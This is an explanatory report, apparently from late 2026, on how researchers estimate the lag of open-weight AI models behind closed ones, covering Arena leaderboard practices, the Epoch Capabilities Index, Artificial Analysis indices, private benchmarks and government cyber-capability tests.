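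New votes after the release gradually reduce an advantage that came from luck, but not one that came from choosing the version best suited to Arena's voters. That version may not be the best for anything else.

The second complaint is that closed developers get more data from Arena. A company that serves its own model through an API sees every prompt Arena sends it and can train on those prompts. Developers whose models run on somebody else's servers could request only 20% of the data on their models. Closed models also appeared more often. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of all comparisons, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. Singh and colleagues estimate that closed developers received 61.4% of the data, 83 open-weight models 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models 8.9%.

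To test how much Arena data helps, researchers trained versions of one model on the same amount of material, varying only the share that came from Arena. They then compared the versions on ArenaHard, a set of test prompts drawn from Arena's users. The model won 23.5% of its comparisons when trained with no Arena data and 49.9% when trained with 70% Arena data. Training on real people's requests could in principle make a model more useful to everyone, but results on other tests improved little, so the gain looks more like adaptation to the leaderboard.

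Arena also stopped showing many older models to users. It had officially retired 47, but Singh and colleagues counted 205 that had almost stopped appearing in comparisons without an announcement, and 64% of these were open-weight or open-source. Users never compare a retired model with newer ones, so its score is less reliable because it depends on old votes and indirect comparisons through other models.

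Most of these practices would tend to exaggerate the lead of closed models over open ones. Private testing fits this pattern less well, because the company that used it most was Meta, then the leading American developer of open-weight models. Singh and colleagues do not estimate how many points of the gap come from these practices. Their data ends in April 2025, before any model in the current top 15 was released.

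### The Llama 4 case

Meta ran its private tests just before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. The company advertised a high Arena score for Llama 4 Maverick, but the score belonged to an "experimental" version tuned for conversation, and Meta published the weights of a different version. Arena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made this clearer.

In LMArena's example table, the experimental version of Maverick is 6 points ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In November 2026, the published version was about 80 points behind the same Google model and ranked 260th on the Text Arena. The drop of almost 90 points is approximate, because the tables use different data and possibly different settings, but it is several times what chance could explain. The experimental version was not open, so its score does not measure the gap between open and closed models. Stanford HAI evidently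 left it out, since its highest score for Meta is 1,335.

Meta disputed the accusations, which according to Stanford HAI included a claim that it had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions. Although Meta had advertised the score, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, questioned the leaderboard's value. In an interview quoted in Willison's *25 posts tagged “chatbot-arena”*, he said, perhaps rightly, that leaderboards like Arena favour a narrow set of uses, "often not actually what any normal person does in your product".

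When *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared, Arena rejected its conclusions. Arena replied that it publishes only the score of the version a company releases, and that a company is not treated unfairly just because another submits more models for testing. Publishing only that score prevents a company from advertising the score of one version while selling another, but the company can still test 27 versions and release the one with the highest score.

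The rules have become stricter and more public since then. The policy LMArena (2025) issued that September promised a public log of all changes in method. In the same month, the company began marking scores from votes on an unreleased model as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after the release. Arena's April 2026 policy requires access to a model for at least 30 days, and a developer that wants an early score must publicly promise to release the model within two weeks of that score. Singh and colleagues had asked for more in their first recommendation, which was that Arena permanently publish the score of every version tested, including those a company drops.

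### What voters can't judge

A vote records which answer a user preferred. People often ask about things they do not know, so they may be unable to tell whether an answer is correct, and a well-written wrong answer can win the vote. Stanford HAI makes the same point about its own use of Arena and treats the scores as a complement to other tests. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a critique of claims about AI progress, goes further and argues that these leaderboards measure how persuasive an answer is to typical users with typical questions.

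Typical questions are also fairly easy. When Arena introduced a category for expert-level prompts in November 2025, only 5.5% of all prompts qualified, and the company found that these separated the models more sharply. On a simple request, two good models will both do well, so voters choose by taste or declare a tie. An overall gap of 39 points could therefore understate the difference on hard problems.

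Anthropic's results suggest that this is happening. Claude Fable 5.2 was at the frontier on the benchmark index that Raschka used, but it was only eighth on the Text Arena in November, with 1,502 points. Claude Opus 4.6, which joined the board in February, had 1,503, so Arena's voters registered no improvement between the two models. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic concentrated on programming and long tasks during those months, which may not have improved casual chat.

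For the same reason, the Text Arena is a poor guide to how many months open models are behind. Kimi K3, with 1,487 points, trailed the nine-month-old Opus 4.6 by more than the margin of error, although Raschka estimated that the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the frontier.

Long tasks are the largest omission from these leaderboards. People comparing two answers side by side usually judge them in a minute or two, but an agent may work for hours on a program that fails only when someone runs it. Arena opened a leaderboard for agents, Agent Arena, in June 2026 to address this. It takes into account failed commands, complaints, whether users download the resulting files, and whether they have to try again.

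Arena is still changing its method. Its measure of how well a model responds to correction at first gave no credit to models that needed no correction, so Arena rewrote it in September. In October it replaced its measure of command-line errors, which had ignored sessions without errors, and many models' rankings changed as a result.

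## Benchmark indices and the lag in months

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of marking the answers, so a persuasive wrong answer usually earns nothing. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models all score close to the maximum and the test no longer separates them. Nearly every model of 2023 would have scored near zero on a test hard enough to separate the models of 2026. Developers also report results on different tests, so two models may have no test in common. To measure how many months one model is behind another, researchers therefore combine many benchmarks into a single scale that covers several years.

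### How the ECI turns many tests into one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. The ECI treats models as the students and benchmarks as the exams, and estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty in one calculation.

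Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for the score a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability (its ECI score). *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and *α* is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The curve has the same S shape as Arena's formula for win rates, with a benchmark in place of the opposing model.

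Two benchmarks of equal difficulty can have very different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

ARC-AGI is good at separating models with ECI scores near its difficulty of 145. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, compared with about 35 on WeirdML. But models far above 145 all score close to 100% on ARC-AGI, and models far below it all score close to 0%, while WeirdML still separates them.

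A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the recorded scores. Models tested on both an old and a new benchmark connect the two. If a 2024 model scored 90% on the old benchmark and 10% on the new one, the new one must be much harder. A 2026 model tested only on the new benchmark can then go on the same scale as a 2023 model tested only on the old one. Scores near 0% or 100% are weak evidence, so Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%.

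The scale is arbitrary: Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the other scores follow from those two. As on Arena, only differences between scores are meaningful. An eight-point gain on this scale would raise a model's result from 50% to about 65% on a test with WeirdML's slope, and to about 84% on a test with ARC-AGI's.

Epoch AI also compares the ECI with the time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit research group. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When the ECI launched, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a gain of eight points would mean tasks about three times as long.

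Epoch AI refits the whole scale when new results come in, so a model's score can change even when the model has not. Moonshot's Kimi K2 from July 2025 scored 134.8 in the table Epoch AI published in October 2025 and 140.6 in the May 2026 table. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 also rose from 138.3 to 143.4, so the gap between the two models narrowed only from 3.5 points to 2.8. Comparing scores from different tables could create or hide a gap of several points.

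The ECI's accuracy depends on the scores that go into it. Epoch AI runs some tests itself and takes other scores from independent leaderboards, but it also uses developers' own reports, which may include only flattering results. A single scale also undervalues specialised models, which can be excellent in one field and still get a low ECI.

Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the ECI, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and some of the company's researchers helped write it. The index also ranks the company's models. Epoch AI owns the index and publishes the code, so outsiders can check the calculation.

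### The two Artificial Analysis indices

Artificial Analysis publishes one index for comparing current models and another for following progress over time. The first, the Intelligence Index, which news reports usually quote, is a weighted average, and the company chooses the weights. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, which has nine tests in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Each category counts for a quarter of the index. In a snapshot by Raschka, the French model Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in general knowledge, which gives an overall score of about 26.

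The weight given to each test affects how models rank. A test of long business projects and a test of changes to real open-source programs each count for 15% of the score. Another 5% depends on how rarely a model guesses when it lacks a fact, so a model can gain points by declining to answer. Someone who needs a model only for programming might rank the same models differently.

Artificial Analysis replaces the tests in its index as models master them. Its *AI Model Evaluations* now marks many once-prominent tests as "legacy", including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions that its creators intended as the last exam of its kind. Each new version of the index changes the scores of existing models. On July 17, 2026, Kimi K3 had 57 points and the leader, Claude Fable 5, had 60. By mid-September the index had moved to version 4.3, and Tom's Hardware found K3, which hadn't changed,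 at 44 and the new leader, Claude Fable 5.1, at 53. The gap had grown from three points to nine, but we can't tell from these scores alone how much of the increase came from Anthropic's newer model and how much from the new tests.

Mixing versions can also produce a false lag. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led with 51 points when version 4.0 came out. In June 2026, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 also had 51 points, but on version 4.1. Anyone who compared the two scores would conclude that GLM-5.2 had taken six months to catch up with GPT-5.2. On version 4.1, GLM-5.2 matched the closed model GPT-5.4, which was only 3.4 months older. The blogger datamager, who recalculated the index's history from archived data, considers the resets deliberate choices rather than mistakes, but argues that raw scores cannot be compared over time.

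The company's other index, the Progress Index, avoids this problem. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes it as an estimate of general capability, made by applying item response theory to the firm's own tests, so it works on the same principle as the ECI. The company uses it to chart open-weight models against closed ones, and countries against each other, over time. Its scores are in the hundreds and are not comparable with those of the Intelligence Index or the ECI.

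### From points to months

Any such scale gives two measures of how far an open-weight model is behind closed models. The score gap is the difference in points between the open model and the best closed model on the same day, and the lag is the time since a closed model first reached the open model's level.

The lag can be calculated for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released on April 20, 2026. It has 151.6 points in Epoch AI's table of May 2026. The first closed model to reach that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on November 18, 2025, with 153.5 points. GPT-5 had reached 150.0 in August 2025 and GPT-5 Pro 150.2 in October, both below K2.6. K2.6 came out 153 days after Gemini 3 Pro, a lag of five months.

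On the day K2.6 was released, the best closed model was GPT-5.4 Pro, with 157.7 points, 6.1 more than K2.6. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, with 159.4 points, and the score gap grew to almost 8. The lag grew only from 153 to 156 days, because the new model did not change the date when closed models had passed K2.6's level.

Small errors in the scores can greatly change a lag calculated this way. Kimi K2.5, released on January 27, 2026, scored 148.22 points. OpenAI's o3-pro, released in June 2025, scored 148.13, slightly too low to match K2.5, so the first closed model at K2.5's level was GPT-5 in August. That makes the lag 173 days. If K2.5 had scored a tenth of a point less, o3-pro would have counted as a match and the lag would have been 231 days. The confidence interval for K2.5's score is more than nine points wide.

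### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI therefore adds a statistical test. Its estimate of May 2026 covers each day from January 1 to May 28, and the calculation for each day has three steps:

1. Take the open-weight model with the highest ECI available on that day.
2. Find the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better than it.
3. Count the days since that date.

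The average over all the days is the lag.

Epoch AI uses a bootstrap to decide what counts as "significantly better". It repeatedly draws scores at random from the full set of benchmark results, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and refits the ECI each time. If the open model scores higher than the older leader in at least 5% of these refits, Epoch AI treats it as having plausibly caught up.

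Comparing the two models within each refit is more precise than checking whether their confidence intervals overlap. The intervals for K2.6 (148.4 to 159.3) and GPT-5.4 Pro (155.1 to 165.4) overlap by about four points, but the two scores probably tend to rise and fall together across refits, so GPT-5.4 Pro could be ahead in nearly all refits.

The 5% rule favours open models, because an open model can count as having caught up even if it is probably still worse. Under this rule, K2.6 might count as matching GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 154.2 points, but not the two stronger models released on February 5, 2026. The lag on K2.6's release day would then be 75 days instead of 153. This example is hypothetical because the published table doesn't include the paired results.

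Epoch AI found an average lag of four months with the 5% rule and six months without it, when the open model's score had to be strictly higher. The average score gap was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024. As a rough check, the 8-point score gap equals about seven months at that rate, which is closer to the strict estimate than to the headline one. Four months is therefore best read as a cautious estimate of how far behind open models can be shown to be. The most likely lag for that period was nearer six months.

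### Has the lag grown or shrunk?

Epoch AI's earlier estimate, from October 2025, was a lag of three months, or 7 points. The increase to four months is weak evidence that open models fell further behind. The older figure averages the lag over almost three years, from January 2023 to October 2025, while the newer one covers only five months, in which three or four open-weight models held the lead. One release a few weeks earlier or later could have changed the newer figure noticeably.

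In November 2024, before it had the ECI, Epoch AI estimated the lag at about a year. Most of the difference between that estimate and the later three-month average must come from the change of method rather than from open models catching up, because the average includes 2023 and 2024, the same period that the older estimate described. If the lag had been a year throughout that period, the average up to October 2025 would have been at least seven months, even if the lag had then dropped to zero.

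A change of index can have a similar effect. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the developer yaroslavvb (2026) calculated lags by applying version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index to models of all ages. The largest lag was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek-V3, which matched Claude 3 Opus in December 2024. In Epoch AI's ECI table, DeepSeek-V3 is six points ahead of Claude 3 Opus, and the first closed models to match it are OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini from September 2024, which makes the lag three and a half months. The ECI is probably the better guide here, because it includes tests suited to the models of 2024. Older models all score low on the harder tests in version 4.1, and yaroslavvb warns that their order at the bottom of the scale is unreliable.

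The lag also depends on the skill. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture. In October, it found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

### The lag in late 2026

The most recent estimate, Raschka's from December 3, 2026, uses the Progress Index. For each major open-weight release, Raschka looked for the first closed model that had matched or exceeded its score. Raschka did not allow for statistical error, so the method resembles Epoch AI's strict version.

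| Open-weight model | Weights released | Lag at release | A closed model had reached its score by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 23, 2024 | 71 days | May 13, 2024 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 20, 2025 | 130 days | September 12, 2024 |
| Kimi K3 | July 27, 2026 | 95 days | April 23, 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 4, 2026 | 64 days | September 1, 2026 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 1, 2026 | 175 days | June 9, 2026 |

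The dates in the last column follow from the lags. The first three are the release dates of OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5.5, and the last two are those of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.

By December 3, K3.1 Pro's lag had grown from 64 days to 93, though the model had not changed. Its score still matched what closed models had reached on September 1, and 29 more days had passed. The lag of the best open-weight model grows by a day every day until a better one comes out, and then drops suddenly. If no other open-weight model beat Kimi K3 before K3.1 Pro arrived, the lag rose from 95 days in July to 195 days in early November, and then fell to 64.

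This pattern explains why estimates from the same month can differ so much. A measurement on November 3 would have shown a lag of more than six months, and one taken a day later would have shown two months. Lags measured at release are the most favourable to open models, because that is when each model is least far behind. An average over every day, like Epoch AI's, better describes what users of open models can expect. From the release of K3 to that of K3.1 Pro, this average would have been about 145 days, or nearly five months.

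The starting date matters too. Counted from K3.1 Pro's API launch instead of the release of its weights, the lag was 52 days.

On December 3, K3.1 Pro had 337 points and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. This 31-point gap corresponds to a lag of only three months, while the 14 points between K3.1 Pro and Ergo, which has 323, correspond to almost three more months. The closed frontier rose unevenly, which explains the difference. It gained at most about 14 points between June 9 and September 1, then about 31 in the next three months. When the frontier speeds up, the score gap can grow quickly while the lag grows by only one day each day.

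The same thing happened on the Intelligence Index in June. GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind by yaroslavvb's calculation, but it scored nine points below Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released about a week earlier. The score gap is more relevant to a user choosing a model today, because it compares what is available now. The lag is more useful for estimating when a downloadable model will be able to do something that only closed models can do now.

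Lags can also exaggerate small differences between open models. No closed model scored 337 or more between June 9 and September 1. An open model scoring just above Fable 5 would therefore have had the same reference date as K3.1 Pro, while one scoring just below it would have been 84 days further behind. Some of the three months between Ergo and K3.1 Pro may come from Anthropic's release schedule.

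### Mozilla's estimate from task length

Mozilla estimated the lag from METR's time horizons rather than an index. Its September 2026 report, which uses data up to September 1, estimated that closed models could handle tasks that take human experts 8 to 12 hours. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla fitted trends to the data for open and closed models and found that open models reach the same task length about 4.4 months after closed models.

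A time horizon is easier to interpret than an index score because it is a number of hours. But Mozilla's result depends on time horizons growing exponentially and on having enough measurements to estimate the growth rates. Mozilla calculated that time horizons double every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about a year, so the 4.4-month figure can only describe the lag at one moment.

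The fit may also use few measurements of open models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR sometimes tests models long after their release or not at all. A commenter on the forum post *How far behind are open models?* noted that the last Chinese model METR had tested was Kimi K2, in November 2025. Its time horizon was 58 minutes, about the same as that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. That single comparison suggests a lag of eight or nine months, about twice Mozilla's figure.

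Tom's Hardware points out that Mozilla's figure agrees with Epoch AI's four months. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI's figure includes the allowance for statistical error. Without that allowance, the figure would be six months.

All these estimates concern the best open-weight models, which are too large for most people to run themselves. According to Mozilla, the best open model that fits on a single server was 10 points below the top of the Intelligence Index, and the best that fits on one graphics processor was 23 points below. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. The lag is therefore probably longer for someone with one such card than for someone who pays a hosting company to run Kimi.

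### Models that developers have not released

None of these methods can count a closed model that has no public test results. Epoch AI gives this as one of two reasons its estimate may be too low. The other is that open-weight models do worse on private tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

A benchmark index can lack scores for capable models. In April 2026, AISI observed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began, in Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and in GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's table from the end of May has a score for GPT-5.5 but no entry for Mythos Preview. It lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased, without a score. If either unscored model was better overall than GPT-5.5 Pro, the true score gap that spring was larger than 8 points.

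Open-weight models can be missing as well. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out on April 24, 2026, and took the lead among open models on the Intelligence Index, according to yaroslavvb, but it has no score in Epoch AI's May table. If it was also better than K2.6 on the ECI, the lag for the last five weeks of Epoch AI's period was shorter than the calculation assumed. Anyone can fill this gap by downloading the model and running the tests, but only the developer can fill the gap left by an unreleased model.

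Even if a developer publishes scores for such a model, they may not solve the problem. Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, which uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. hugobowne explains in *Epoch AI* that the results are not directly comparable with the public ECI because too few tests connect the two.

The size of the error depends on how long developers wait before releasing their models. If a closed developer waits four months and an open one waits one month, the real lag is three months longer than the public figures show. A change in these delays can also look like a change in the lag. If closed developers stopped releasing models for half a year but continued to train them, open models could catch up with the public frontier, and the measured lag would fall to zero even if the real lag had not changed.

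This error doesn't matter to a business that wants to buy or download a model, since it can't use an unreleased model anyway. But a government may want to know how long after a dangerous capability first exists it will be available for download. To correct for the error, it would have to add the closed developer's delay before release to the public lag, and outsiders rarely know how long that delay is.

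## Private benchmarks and government tests

Most of the benchmarks used for these lag estimates are public, so the companies whose models are tested can read the questions. A model's score can then rise without the model becoming more capable.

One cause is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data contains test questions or close copies of them. Developers train language models on text from the web, where people repost benchmark questions and discuss the answers. A model that has seen a question may recall the answer instead of working it out. Developers can search their data for exact copies, but translations and reworded versions are harder to find. An agent with web access can also come across the questions during the test, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, which summarises an analysis by Epoch AI.

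A developer can also tune a model to a known test without training it on the test's questions. It can train the model on thousands of similar problems, and if it checks each new version against the test, it will tend to keep the changes that raise the score. The model gets better at that type of problem, but its score then overstates how well it handles other work.

A private benchmark is a check on both, because its creators don't publish the questions. But to test a closed model, they usually have to send the questions to the developer's servers through its API, and developers may still train on the general type of task.

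Contamination and tuning distort the lag only if they help one group of models more than the other. If they raised every model's score by five points, open-weight models would still reach each score the same amount of time after closed models. If open-weight models fall further behind when the questions are private, that would suggest contamination and tuning help them more on public benchmarks.

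### A clock for each score threshold

*How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 study, measures the gap between open and proprietary models on eight private and nine public benchmarks. The private benchmarks include FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), METR's time horizons, WeirdML and two versions of ARC-AGI. The public ones include GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), several mathematics tests and MMLU, an older test of general knowledge.

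For each benchmark, the researchers set a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart. Each data point was the time from when the first closed model crossed a threshold to when the first open-weight model did. If the same two models were first to cross several thresholds on one benchmark, the researchers counted that pair only once. This produced about 110 data points, or six to seven per benchmark.

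OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, crossed thresholds on several benchmarks in September 2024. DeepSeek-R1 crossed some of them 130 days later, in January 2025, so each of those counts as a 4.3-month gap.

The researchers could have assigned this gap to either date. Assigning it to September 2024 gives a forward-looking measure of how long open models took to match what closed models could do then. Assigning it to January 2025 gives a backward-looking measure of how old the closed models' achievement was when an open model matched it.

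They chose the backward-looking measure because many gaps haven't closed yet. Suppose half of all gaps take four months to close and the other half take ten, for an average of seven. Of the gaps that opened six months ago, only the four-month ones have closed by now, so a forward-looking average for that date would be four months. The gaps that close this month include both kinds, and their average is seven. However, a sudden advance by closed models doesn't affect the backward-looking figures until open models catch up with it.

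The study found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. The gap on both kinds of benchmark was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and had grown since. Counting only Chinese open models made little difference from July 2024 onwards, but the lag before then was notably longer. The study dates from about May 2026, before GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out.

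These figures are not comparable with a lag measured on the day a model is released, such as Raschka's 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. For example, the study includes a gap of about ten months that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 closed on ARC-AGI-2. A commenter objected that K2.5 wasn't ten months behind, and the researchers agreed. K2.5 had passed several thresholds at once, and a closed model had reached the lowest of them about ten months earlier. If closed models improve steadily, averaging the lag over thresholds gives the same result as averaging it over every day. The closest comparison is therefore Epoch AI's daily average of six months, before its allowance for statistical error. That is at the top of the study's range for public tests and below its range for private ones.

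### How much of the difference is contamination?

In the study, open models lag almost twice as far on private benchmarks as on public ones, but contamination and tuning may explain only part of the difference. Most of the public benchmarks resemble exams, while the private ones lean towards puzzles, research mathematics and long tasks. If open models are weaker at these, they would lag further on the private benchmarks even if every question were public. The researchers found the largest gap in reasoning, but all three of their reasoning benchmarks are private, so they could not separate the two explanations.

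The researchers also found that only three of the nine public benchmarks had comparable scores from a single independent evaluator. Many scores on the other six came from developers, who choose their own test settings. If developers of open models chose favorable settings more often than other developers did, the lag on public benchmarks would look too short even without contamination.

Some of the private tests are not fully private. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, and the ARC-AGI questions have been sent through closed developers' APIs. Any benefit would have gone to closed models, which would then have crossed thresholds too early. Because the gap is measured from those crossings, the researchers conclude that these two tests may exaggerate it.

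Luck can also help closed models cross a threshold early, because most benchmarks test more closed models than open ones, and a model just below the threshold can cross it through a lucky run. If each of five closed models has a 10% chance of such a run, the chance that at least one crosses early is 41%, compared with 10% for a single open model.

The effect of the judgement calls is harder to predict. No benchmark has tested every important model, so the researchers used Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model from Anthropic, to decide in each case whether an untested model would probably have crossed the threshold first. They published its reasons and overruled it in several cases, always to accept a data point it had rejected.

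Most of these problems would make the private lag too long or the public lag too short, so keeping questions secret probably has a smaller effect than the four months between the two estimates. The researchers speculate that the lag is longer on real work than on private tests, because closed developers have more business customers to learn from and depend less on benchmark scores.

Later tests of realistic office work have had mixed results. In AA-Briefcase, a fully private benchmark, models produce spreadsheets, presentations and similar documents from thousands of input files. According to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), Kimi K3 came second in July with 1,543 points, behind Claude Fable 5 with 1,574 and ahead of every other closed model. Its predecessor, K2.6, scored 816. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on June 9, so K3's lag on this test was 48 days when its weights came out. In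 October, however, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that no model reliably met Epoch's standards and that open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks.

The subject of a private test seems to matter at least as much as its secrecy. On the hardest part of FrontierMath, Kimi K3 solved about 39% of the problems, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved nearly 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*.

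In Epoch AI's furniture test, a model gets a photo of IKEA furniture being assembled and the official instructions, and must identify which step went wrong and how. The testers took 60 photos while assembling three pieces of furniture with deliberate mistakes. The best score rose from 28% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to 80% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Kimi K3, the best open-weight model, was about seven months behind, compared with about 4.4 months on general capability, according to IT之家's *让 AI 学会“挑刺”*. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 couldn't be tested because they don't accept images.

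With 60 photos, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about ±13 points, and all the photos come from the same three builds. Epoch AI, quoted in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini*, warns that the results may not apply to other physical tasks. The seven-month figure is better evidence that open models are weak at understanding images than that public tests overstate their abilities.

### The same weights on different servers

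Anyone can host an open-weight model, and some providers do it badly. Epoch AI tested Z.ai's GLM-4.6 on GPQA Diamond through 15 API providers, and The Decoder reports that scores ranged from about 80% to under 40%, even though the weights were supposed to be the same. Some providers cut answers short, allowed fewer tokens than they advertised, or passed on the wrong settings.

Hosting problems tend to be worst just after a model's release, when people most want to know how far behind it is. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, found a 23-point difference on one benchmark between its own API and standard interfaces. In a study with thresholds five points apart, an error that large could hide four or five crossings.

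Poor hosting particularly affects private benchmarks. METR, Epoch AI and WeirdML's creators avoid sending their questions to Chinese developers, so they use other companies to host Chinese open models. That protects the questions, but the models may perform below their real ability. Some of the extra lag on private tests could therefore come from poor hosting, though the 17-benchmark study doesn't estimate how much.

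An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, the program that gives the model tools and passes the results back to it. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairs to real programs, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

An evaluator can avoid the hosting problem by running the weights on its own machines, as CAISI, the US government's testing body, did with GLM-5.2. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), staff downloaded the weights and ran a compressed version, apparently the one Z.ai offers to customers. To check their setup, they reproduced Z.ai's published results on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics exam. This check would catch a serious fault, but it may miss one that appears only when an agent works for a long time.

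The wording of a prompt can affect test scores. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommended for the mathematics tests and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. That drop is larger than the difference between most leading models on those tests.

### Government tests of cyber capability

AISI, the British testing body, has measured the cyber capabilities of leading models since 2023. It wants to know how long defenders have before anyone can download a model with the abilities of today's best closed models.

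AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports how models performed on 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill. Of these, 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and eight an expert. Models had five attempts at each task. AISI has 96 such tasks but used the 70 that allow comparison with older results.

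GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

Both models did worse on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack that requires planning over 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of cyber capability.

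AISI's overall estimate of 4 to 7 months therefore applies to GLM-5.2, the best open model it tested. DeepSeek V4 Pro was more than 7 months behind on the simulation. AISI gives the simulations less weight because it has fewer of them and can't tell whether a model stops because it lacks cyber skill or because it loses track of a long task.

In earlier internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. The new results on narrow tasks, four and five months, are below that range, but the result of almost seven months on the simulation is within it. The evidence that the lag has shrunk therefore comes mainly from the narrow tasks. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, an earlier AISI publication, gave a lag of four to eight months for general capability, but that figure came from other organisations' data, so comparing it with the new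 results would not show a trend.

AISI believes its set-up slightly underestimates open models, because AISI didn't look for the settings that suit them best. It also checked whether its token limit affected the comparison. When it allowed 20 times as many tokens per task and used all 96 tasks, the open models still matched the same closed ones.

Kimi K3 came out too late for that study, so AISI and CAISI tested it together in July, while it was still available only through an API. The table combines results from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) with the exact benchmark scores that The Decoder reported.

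| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, a public test with 41 tasks | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open model at cyber tasks a month earlier, but the gap between K3 and the best American models was much larger. K3 finished the simulation in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two most reliable closed models. On ExploitBench, it never reached the most severe level of success, which the leading models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

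The two institutes did not convert these results into months. Their estimate of K3's overall cyber capability has a wide margin of error because it comes from ExploitBench alone. Scores on that benchmark also depend on the set-up. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at only 21.4% two weeks earlier, so a difference of a few points between two reports means little.

The American models were tested without the filters their developers normally use to block dangerous requests. The results compare what the models can do, but a customer who asks a closed model for the same work may get a refusal.

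### Epoch AI's cyber index

Epoch AI has also built a cybersecurity version of its capability index, the Cyber ECI, from about fifteen benchmarks. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that on October 16, 2026, the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, which matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

| Model | Month | Cyber ECI |
|---|---|---|
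| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | – | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Best in October 2026 | 171 |

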